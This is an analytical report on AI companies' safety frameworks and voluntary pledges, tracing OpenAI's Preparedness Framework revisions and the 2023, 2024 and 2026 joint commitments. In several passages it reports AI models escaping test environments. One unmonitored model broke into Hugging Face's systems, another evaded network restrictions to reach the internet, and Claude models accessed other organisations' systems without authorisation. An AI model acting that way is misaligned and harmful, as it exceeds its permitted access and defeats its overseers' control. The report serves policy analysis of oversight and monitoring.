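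OpenAI scored each risk twice, once for the model without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower. It could keep developing a model only if that score was High or lower, except for work to make the model safer. OpenAI (2023) also promised tighter security for any model that scored High or Critical without safeguards.

If a model could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known pathogen, it would score High without safeguards. OpenAI could keep training it, but could not release it until refusals, filters or access limits lowered its score to Medium.

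OpenAI committed to pause at a fixed threshold, but it wrote and graded the tests itself. It also called its definitions of the risk levels speculative and expected to refine them.

### A better question with no pass mark

The main differences between the beta and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are these:

| Clause | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
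| Risks that can block a release | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement | Looser |
| Critical level for cyberattacks | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Better evidence, no fixed score |
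| Condition for further development | A score of High or lower with safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard | Unclear |
| Use inside the company | No separate rule | Safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use, at High for cyberattacks | Tighter |
| Rivals | No clause | A competitor clause | Looser |
| Outside checking | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests "when available and feasible" | Looser |
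| Changes to the framework | Each proposal sets out evidence for and against | A review at least once a year | Mixed |

OpenAI now writes a Safeguards Report in place of the second score. The report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which OpenAI's Board can reverse. OpenAI noted that the reports are similar to ones in Anthropic's policy, so at least this idea had spread from one rival to another.

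OpenAI called its old method, which repeated the capability tests on the safeguarded model, a "flawed approach". Presumably this is because a model can get a low score on a biology test by refusing every question, even if a determined user could quickly get round the refusals. A Safeguards Report addresses that problem. But OpenAI described its examples of safeguards as illustrations, not a checklist, and did not set a performance level that safeguards must reach.

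In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but thought the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate. The critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

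That judgement is fair for the release conditions. OpenAI replaced a poor measurement that had a fixed limit with a better assessment that has none. It could have kept a limit as well, for instance by requiring the safeguards to withstand paid testers for a set number of hours.

### Persuasion, Low and Medium

Under the beta version, a model scored High on persuasion if its output could match the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI could not release a model at either level without safeguards that lowered the score.

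In version 2, OpenAI limited the framework to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

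Those measures may well address propaganda better than a release test does, since much of the harm depends on who uses the model and at what scale. But they govern what a model does and what customers do with it, and under the framework no level of persuasive ability now stops OpenAI from releasing a model.

OpenAI also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group, Research Categories, which it studies without fixed thresholds, reasoning that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to obtain. It put a model's ability to survive and copy itself in the same group. If a model gains that ability, OpenAI's listed response is to start tracking the ability as a full category, whereas under the beta the model would already have been Critical. Anthropic had similarly demoted self-replication six months earlier.

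Version 2 made the Critical level for AI research harder to reach. In the beta, OpenAI's example was a model that could independently find and confirm a twofold gain in computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI also has a lower level for AI research, called High, but its specific guideline at that level covers only security.

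OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This seems to conflict with the beta, in which a model could be released only if it scored Medium or below. That limit may never have constrained OpenAI, which said in 2025 that even without safeguards its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Still, outsiders can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium, which would have been an early sign that it was getting closer to High.

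### Missing from the change log

OpenAI listed twelve changes at the end of version 2, including some that loosened the framework. For example, it said it was giving less priority to the safety drills that the beta had recommended holding at least once a year. The list omits at least three other changes that loosened the framework.

In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models it had retrained for a particular kind of misuse, because retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. Version 2 mentions retraining only as an example of what testers might do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Testing without retraining makes sense for customers who can only send prompts, but someone who steals the weights can retrain the model.

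OpenAI also dropped its promise to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Elsewhere in the document, it explained that models could now gain abilities without as much extra training, which makes compute a poorer warning sign. But it did not set another fixed trigger, and testing during development now depends on whether OpenAI's forecasts and threat models justify it.

The third omission is the beta's commitment to outside audits. Under the beta, independent third parties "will" audit the test results, at intervals chosen by the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2, OpenAI first decides whether a release needs deeper testing, then works with third parties if they are available and the work is feasible. The beta's commitment was vague about timing, but it did not depend on OpenAI deciding that a release needed checking.

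### Two reasons to slow down

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because staff had underestimated its abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A stricter testing rule might have corrected the underestimate, but this is uncertain because the breach itself happened during a test.

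A second cause for concern followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave both reasons for slowing its work. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring and now wanted stronger evidence throughout training that models behaved as intended.

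The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the document to cover the new safeguards across training and release, and intended to involve outside organisations. It did not give a date. The Next Web also noted that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework.

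The Hugging Face breach does not fully explain the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slower work on Astra as a requirement of the existing framework. OpenAI had written that requirement more than a year before the breach, and it now had a visible effect.

### The first model at Critical

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026) but restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a smaller group.

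The lower Critical threshold in version 2 may have affected Astra's classification. Under the beta, OpenAI could have argued that Astra belonged at High because it did not find flaws in *all* software. But Astra might have reached Critical anyway, because both versions also apply that level to a model that plans and carries out novel attacks from a general instruction.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule about development. Under version 2, the company should "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI stopped a large part of its Astra work but continued some training and evaluation under stricter controls.

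OpenAI can defend this in two ways. First, it had not yet determined that Astra was at Critical, and the framework elsewhere calls for additional safeguards, not a complete halt, when the company forecasts that a model will reach that level. Second, by the time it made the designation, it had described in its posts what it required for Astra, and Version 2 does not specify where the company must set out a Critical standard or how detailed it must be.

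So a breach would be hard to prove. However, OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, and apparently it did not. The full text still describes security controls and example safeguards for High models only. OpenAI alone decided that it had specified enough to proceed, and outsiders had no published Critical standard to check that decision against.

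The judgement about release was just as hard to check. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also used filters and other protections. Version 2 does not require a particular refusal rate, so the 91.5 percent figure cannot be used to determine whether Astra met the framework's standard for release.

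Even so, Astra is one of the informative cases, because the model had reached a threshold, the safeguards were expensive, and OpenAI was competing with other frontier developers. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, announced the designation and released Astra just under four weeks after its first warning. If safety policies are as easy to discard as Hermle and Leicht predicted, the company might instead have redefined or ignored the threshold.

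### What the precautions cost

OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its most specific figure was for monitoring what models are doing. OpenAI estimated that this takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

The Next Web called this "a fifth of the machine", which suggests a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. But OpenAI's estimate covers only the work it monitors, and the company said the overhead varied widely between jobs.

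On 20 September, another model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* described this as the second pause in three months and reported that training resumed in October with stronger protection and no internet connection.

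This second incident came about a month after OpenAI described its stricter controls, so the August measures were incomplete. However, the company responded to a limited escape with a broad stop.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model probably hurts a company more than pausing an experiment, since customers might otherwise have been paying for the model. OpenAI gave this example in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) and said that its new requirements had slowed releases.

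Most of these estimates of the burden come from OpenAI, which has not given them in monetary terms. OpenAI also has a reason to emphasize the burden, because it wants its rivals to accept similar ones. But delaying a training run and withholding a model are real sacrifices, even if the company exaggerates their size.

### Still no third version

Several later documents suggest that version 2 remained in force. OpenAI's 1 September announcement designating Astra linked to the April 2025 framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI used the same High and Critical levels for another model on 5 November. OpenAI presented its 18 November account as an explanation of how it evaluates and manages risk, not as a new version of the framework.

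On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It came out before OpenAI promised a revision in August, so it cannot be that revision. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond legal requirements.

The table compares the measures of 2026 with the nearest provisions in version 2.

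| Measure | Where OpenAI announced it | Nearest provision in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor tool use in training and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Post of 18 August | Monitoring is an example of a possible safeguard |
| Train frontier models without live internet access | Post of 18 November | Limited internet access is an example of a possible safeguard |
| Pause training after an incident | Posts and statements from August onwards | A halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies a standard |
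| Complete a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to release | Post of 18 November | Reviews before release and, for some systems, before internal use |
| Link research jobs that use AI agents to an approved safety case | Announcement in November | Safeguards Reports for models that reach a threshold |
| Admit outside assessors to the company | Post of 16 November | Outside tests when available and feasible |

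Safety cases are perhaps the most promising addition, because a reviewer can look for the weak step in the developer's argument. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case. This requirement extends scrutiny to internal work that may never lead to a product. It would be stronger if the framework specified who approves a case and what evidence is enough.

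The embedded assessments could restore some of the outside checking that OpenAI loosened in 2025. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and set out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI described the assessors as a pilot group, and it could end the arrangement after the first phase and still comply with version 2.

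OpenAI also made a promise about AI that improves itself without human involvement, writing that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported. OpenAI added that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI can end the halt for this ability once it has specified its own standard. The promise sets a broader condition, but OpenAI has not added it to the framework.

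### Tighter commitments or tighter practice?

The events of 2026 partly support the idea that incidents tighten commitments. OpenAI publicly promised to update the framework and extended its precautions to research and testing, which version 2 covered only thinly. These precautions have outlasted the pauses. Four months after the breach, the company was still adding to them and had restructured its research systems in ways that would take some effort to reverse.

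But OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after it said it would update the framework. It then released its first Critical model and, in November, a second one for selected customers. It also resumed training again in October. OpenAI could do all of this without finishing the update, so it has less reason to hurry as the incidents recede into the past.

The evidence so far better supports the view that incidents tighten practice. It is too early to tell whether the tightening is temporary, because many of the new measures were still in place in November. The broad training pauses, the strictest measures, ended within weeks, as OpenAI had intended. Monitoring and safety cases are better tests of whether the tightening lasts, because they require continuing resources and OpenAI may be tempted to reduce them after a few months without an incident.

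Moving these measures into the framework would not make them permanent, because OpenAI's leaders can also change the framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members they appoint. But readers could compare the new version with the old one. Because the texts from before and after the 2025 revision are both public, readers can find the loosenings that OpenAI left out of its change log. A post describing what OpenAI did in August 2026, by contrast, would remain accurate even if the company stopped monitoring some of its training next year.

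OpenAI has a competitive reason to avoid binding itself alone. At the end of November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that they cited the training pause as a costly decision OpenAI had made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They did not say how anyone would enforce the standards.

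## Three rounds of pledges made with governments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI can each rewrite their safety frameworks on their own. Governments have tried to get firmer promises by having several developers sign the same text. The White House did this in July 2023, the British and South Korean governments did it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the White House did it again, under a different president, in September 2026.

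A joint pledge might be harder to abandon than a company's own policy, because no signatory can change the shared text alone and each knows that its rivals have made the same promise. But none of the three pledges included a penalty for breaking it, so a company could ignore one if it wanted to.

The pledges became more demanding between 2023 and 2024, when the companies added a promise to stop if they could not control a model's risks. The 2026 text calls for more outside checking than either earlier round, but it does not repeat that promise.

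### Eight promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

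OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July text, which contains eight promises. Before major releases, the companies would have their own staff and outside experts test new models for risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. They would work towards sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments. To protect unreleased model weights, they would limit access to staff who needed it and set up programmes to detect insider threats. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

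The other four promises were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, to publish reports on what models can and can't do, to study risks to society such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight pledges commits a company to stop developing or releasing a model. A company could find that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, report the finding and still release the model without clearly breaking any of them.

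The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this focus on frontier models notable. But it excluded every existing model and could exclude many future ones. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so the commitments would cover a company's new best model even if it was weaker than GPT-4. Without this change, some of the September signatories might never have had a model that the commitments covered.

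The commitments set no deadline. The companies said they intended to keep them in force until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the announcement contained no mechanism for enforcement or compliance.

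The White House described this arrangement as temporary. Its preamble, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". President Biden then issued an executive order on AI, which did not last, but the voluntary commitments remained in place because nobody withdrew them.

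### What companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how much evidence the sixteen companies had published that they were keeping their commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became separate indicators for cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access.

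A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, which is fairly low for yes-or-no questions about public documents. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. That wording presumably also made it hard for the companies to work out what they had promised.

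The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. (The body of the study gives 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores fit the abstract's lower figure.) The next weakest area was reporting of flaws by outsiders, at 34.4 percent, with eight companies on zero. This is surprising, because a company that pays for reports of flaws has good reason to advertise the offer. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only these two had tested for all the risks the commitment listed.

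The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images. That figure is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models often passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9 percent.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The two extra months can't explain much of this gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. Inflection signed in July and scored 36.7 percent, the same as several September signatories. The other six July companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74.4 percent. The scores therefore seem to depend more on the kind of company than on when it signed.

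All these figures measure what companies disclosed, which only partly reflects what they did. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish reports about models. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they secure model weights, because the description could help a thief.

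The scoring was also generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study cannot show a trend because it scored companies at a single date. A company that scored 50 percent might have risen from 20 or fallen from 80. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, since some companies may have been doing the same things before they signed. To find out whether practice had tightened or loosened, someone would have to score the same companies again on the same indicators. Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done for each commitment,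 which would at least give outsiders a starting point.

### A promise not to build

At Seoul on 21 May 2024, companies promised considerably more. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Seven of them had not signed at the White House, including companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

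*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) begins with a list of best practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. The signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it planned to keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one.

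In the strongest promise, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they had no way to hold its risks under the limits they had set.

The British government featured this promise in its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In it, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' "commitments to halt their models where they present extreme risks" and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

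The Seoul commitments also cover more models. They apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, whereas the July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than their predecessors. They also start earlier in a model's development. Companies should assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

The commitments are weaker on outside scrutiny. The companies promised to be open about how they implemented the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit justified. They also promised to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their risks and compliance. A company could keep this last promise by saying that no outsiders took part.

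At the time, the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* called the pledge about the best possible short of every company adopting a specific scaling policy. But it also complained that almost nobody paid attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them.

### Ten frameworks from sixteen companies

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check, because it had a deadline and required a public document. The best indication of who met the deadline is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list drawn up after the four newcomers had joined and while xAI's framework was still a draft. It includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, counting xAI's draft. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection,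 Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted as a framework.

Some of the ten may have published late, but the list is probably close to how things stood at the deadline. Of the four newcomers, only Magic had a framework, bringing the total to eleven of twenty.

Most of the companies that missed the deadline still had no published policy about ten months later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve policies as of December 2025, and the only addition was Nvidia's. The number of original signatories with a policy was still ten out of sixteen. The Seoul text sets no penalty for lateness.

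Four of the twelve published frameworks had no conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. Three had no capability thresholds, but this is less clearly a failure to meet the pledge, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating the risk.

Even so, promising a public document by a set date seems to have helped. Before Seoul, only a few companies had published such policies. Some of the others might have written one anyway, but several companies published their frameworks close to the promised date.

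### Can a company drop its pause commitment and keep the Seoul promise?

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and then removed its own pause commitment in February 2026. Whether that removal is compatible with the Seoul commitments depends mainly on a clause near the start of the Seoul text, which allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, provided that the companies publish updates with their reasons. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop or deploy an uncontrollable model, which is in paragraph IV.

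Read literally, the clause allows a company to change its approaches, including its promise to stop. Anthropic also met the condition by explaining its reasons at length when it published version 3.0. On this reading, it acted consistently with the Seoul commitments.

But the same reading would allow a company to drop almost any commitment. Paragraphs I to VIII contain nearly all the specific undertakings, including the thresholds and the duty to be open with the public. If a company may replace any of them after giving reasons, it is left with a promise to manage risks effectively, be accountable and be appropriately transparent. Governments seem unlikely to have announced a commitment to halt dangerous models if they thought each company could cancel it just by giving reasons.

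On a narrower reading, companies can change how they measure and reduce risks, but not their promise to stop when they fail to reduce them enough. This reading fits the public announcement better and gives some meaning to the word "commit", which the Seoul text uses for the promise to stop.

Even on the narrower reading, editing its policy did not by itself break Anthropic's promise to stop. Anthropic would break that promise by developing or deploying a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds. But paragraph IV also requires companies to set out processes under which they go ahead only if they judge that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds, with no exception for what rivals do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes its promises to delay depend on its rivals, so on the narrower reading it appears to fall short of paragraph IV. OpenAI's competitor clause raises the same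 question.

Anthropic has not clearly broken the promise in practice. In November 2026 it declared that its threshold for AI research had been met, but it had rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low in August, and it paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it has a lot of discretion in deciding when a risk has become intolerable.

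Dropping the pause commitment is therefore consistent with the wording of the Seoul text, but hard to reconcile with the promise that governments announced. The signatories named nobody to settle such questions, so no one has the authority to overrule a company that withdraws a pause commitment and says it is still honouring Seoul.

### Four layers of control

The next joint pledge came more than two years later, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had joined both earlier rounds but did not join this one, and neither did any of the companies based outside the United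 States that had signed at Seoul.

The Accord is about a page long. It calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

Suppose a model in training gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's server. In the first layer of oversight, internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment and should prevent or detect the break-in. In the second, an internal team checks whether the controls worked and makes sure that someone fixes any problem. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and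 the outside auditor and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

The Accord requires controls to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connected that wording with recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

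Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, noted that banks and public companies already use similar layers of internal control, independent testing and board oversight. This approach is attractive because regulators don't have to prescribe every technical safeguard, which might soon be out of date. A company has to show that its controls work, and someone other than its managers has to check them.

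The Accord, however, sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no certification process. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The government's plans for legislation had also become much vaguer. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In the Accord, the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But the companies committed to the four layers whether or not any law required them, whereas the 2023 commitments were due to lapse once regulation arrived.

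### More checking and no promise to stop

The table compares the three rounds on the six features that can make a commitment tighter or looser.

| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A major public release | Risk thresholds that each company sets | No threshold; controls apply during training and deployment |
| Safeguard required | Tests, security for model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, public reports | Mitigations that keep risks below the thresholds; otherwise no development or deployment | Monitoring, and repair of any problems found |
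| Conditions attached | In force until regulation covers the same issues | Approaches may evolve | Applies whether or not the law requires it |
| Models covered | In July, models beyond the industry's best; from September, models beyond the company's own best | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Frontier models |
| Outside checking | Outside experts help test models | Companies explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
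| Procedure for changes | None | Public updates with reasons | None for changes; companies meet regularly to set standards |

The Seoul commitments were tighter than the July 2023 text on most of these features, and they kept the earlier promises as best practices. The main exception was a clause that let companies change their approaches over time, though it required them to give their reasons publicly.

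The Accord requires a company to bring in an outsider for checking, while the Seoul text only required it to explain any role it gave to outsiders. The signatories also promised to monitor whether models behave as intended during training, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models.

But the Accord requires less on safeguards and publication. Its four layers include no threshold for intolerable risk and no promise to halt. If the outside auditor finds that a model's controls don't work, the company should fix them, but it does not have to stop training or withdraw the model in the meantime. The company also does not have to publish the audit, whereas the 2023 signatories promised a public report on every significant new release covered by the commitments.

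The Accord left the earlier pledges in place. Five of its six signatories had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, Nvidia had joined them in February 2025, and all except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges. The Accord's lack of a promise to stop is therefore not strictly a loosening, and it may only reflect the purpose of a one-page document about controls and audits. Still, when the leaders of the six companies made a new joint statement about the dangers of their models, they did not renew the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments.

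OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models days before it signed, so its practice at the time was stricter than the joint text.

### Who may audit

The Accord's main advance over the earlier rounds is the outside auditor, so its value depends heavily on who the auditor is. Mondaq pointed out that the text does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors or tell them what to test. The government does not select or approve them either. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, also noted that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

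Two companies could both comply, and announce that they had passed an independent assessment, after very different reviews. One might give a team of AI researchers access to its unreleased models and internal records for three months and let them publish what they find. The other might pay a consultancy that helped design its controls to examine only three of them, and keep the report private.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, made much the same objection. She wanted auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their work to independent review. She also wanted reports to state what the auditor did not examine, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, and stricter rules on who may audit could help it win business. Her support for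 accreditation therefore warrants caution, but Mondaq's analysis identified the same gap.

Desai argued that an assessment needs two kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything. People who test AI models understand how they behave and how someone might attack them, while professional auditors are used to checking whether a large company follows its own procedures. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could probably use the evaluators it has already given access.

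An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to soften bad news if it expects to be hired again. Its report may still be honest, but outsiders cannot tell because the report is private. The board committee might help if its members are independent and willing to delay a profitable release, but the Accord does not specify what they should do when an auditor finds something serious.

### Dates for December and January

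On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord. SpaceX was listed as a participant in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the dates the White House announced afterwards.

| Date | What the companies should do | How the report describes the obligation |
|---|---|---|
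| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed to" |

This vague pledge gained detail within about two months, without any new law. In September, a company could have kept saying indefinitely that it was still looking for an auditor. Now it has a deadline, and journalists can ask on 1 January whether the company met it.

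The deadlines do not close several of the Accord's gaps. A company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything. The minimum standards are due a month later, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the controls against. The board committee's review has the weakest wording of the four. None of the milestones CNA reported specifies who qualifies as an auditor or requires a company to publish the results.

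It is not yet known whether the companies will meet these dates, but their record after Seoul gives some reason to expect that they will. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had frameworks around the Seoul deadline, though xAI's was a draft, and Nvidia published one after joining late. Like publishing a framework, hiring an auditor and holding a committee meeting are definite tasks, and a company can do both without delaying a model.

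## How rival companies pull commitments down and up

A developer can hire an outside auditor whatever its rivals do. Holding back a model is harder if rivals don't do the same, because customers can buy from them instead. Several developers have therefore put clauses about competitors in their safety frameworks.

Most of these clauses address only careless rivals, and let a company loosen its safeguards in response. Under Anthropic's latest clause, the company should also improve its safeguards when a rival does better. But in the clearest recent case of one company raising its commitments to match another's, OpenAI copied a pledge by Anthropic without any clause requiring it to.

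### From rogue states to ordinary competitors

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included a narrow exception in a footnote: the company could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A competitor with slightly weaker filters would have fallen far short of that. Anthropic would make the decision, but only in consultation with governments.

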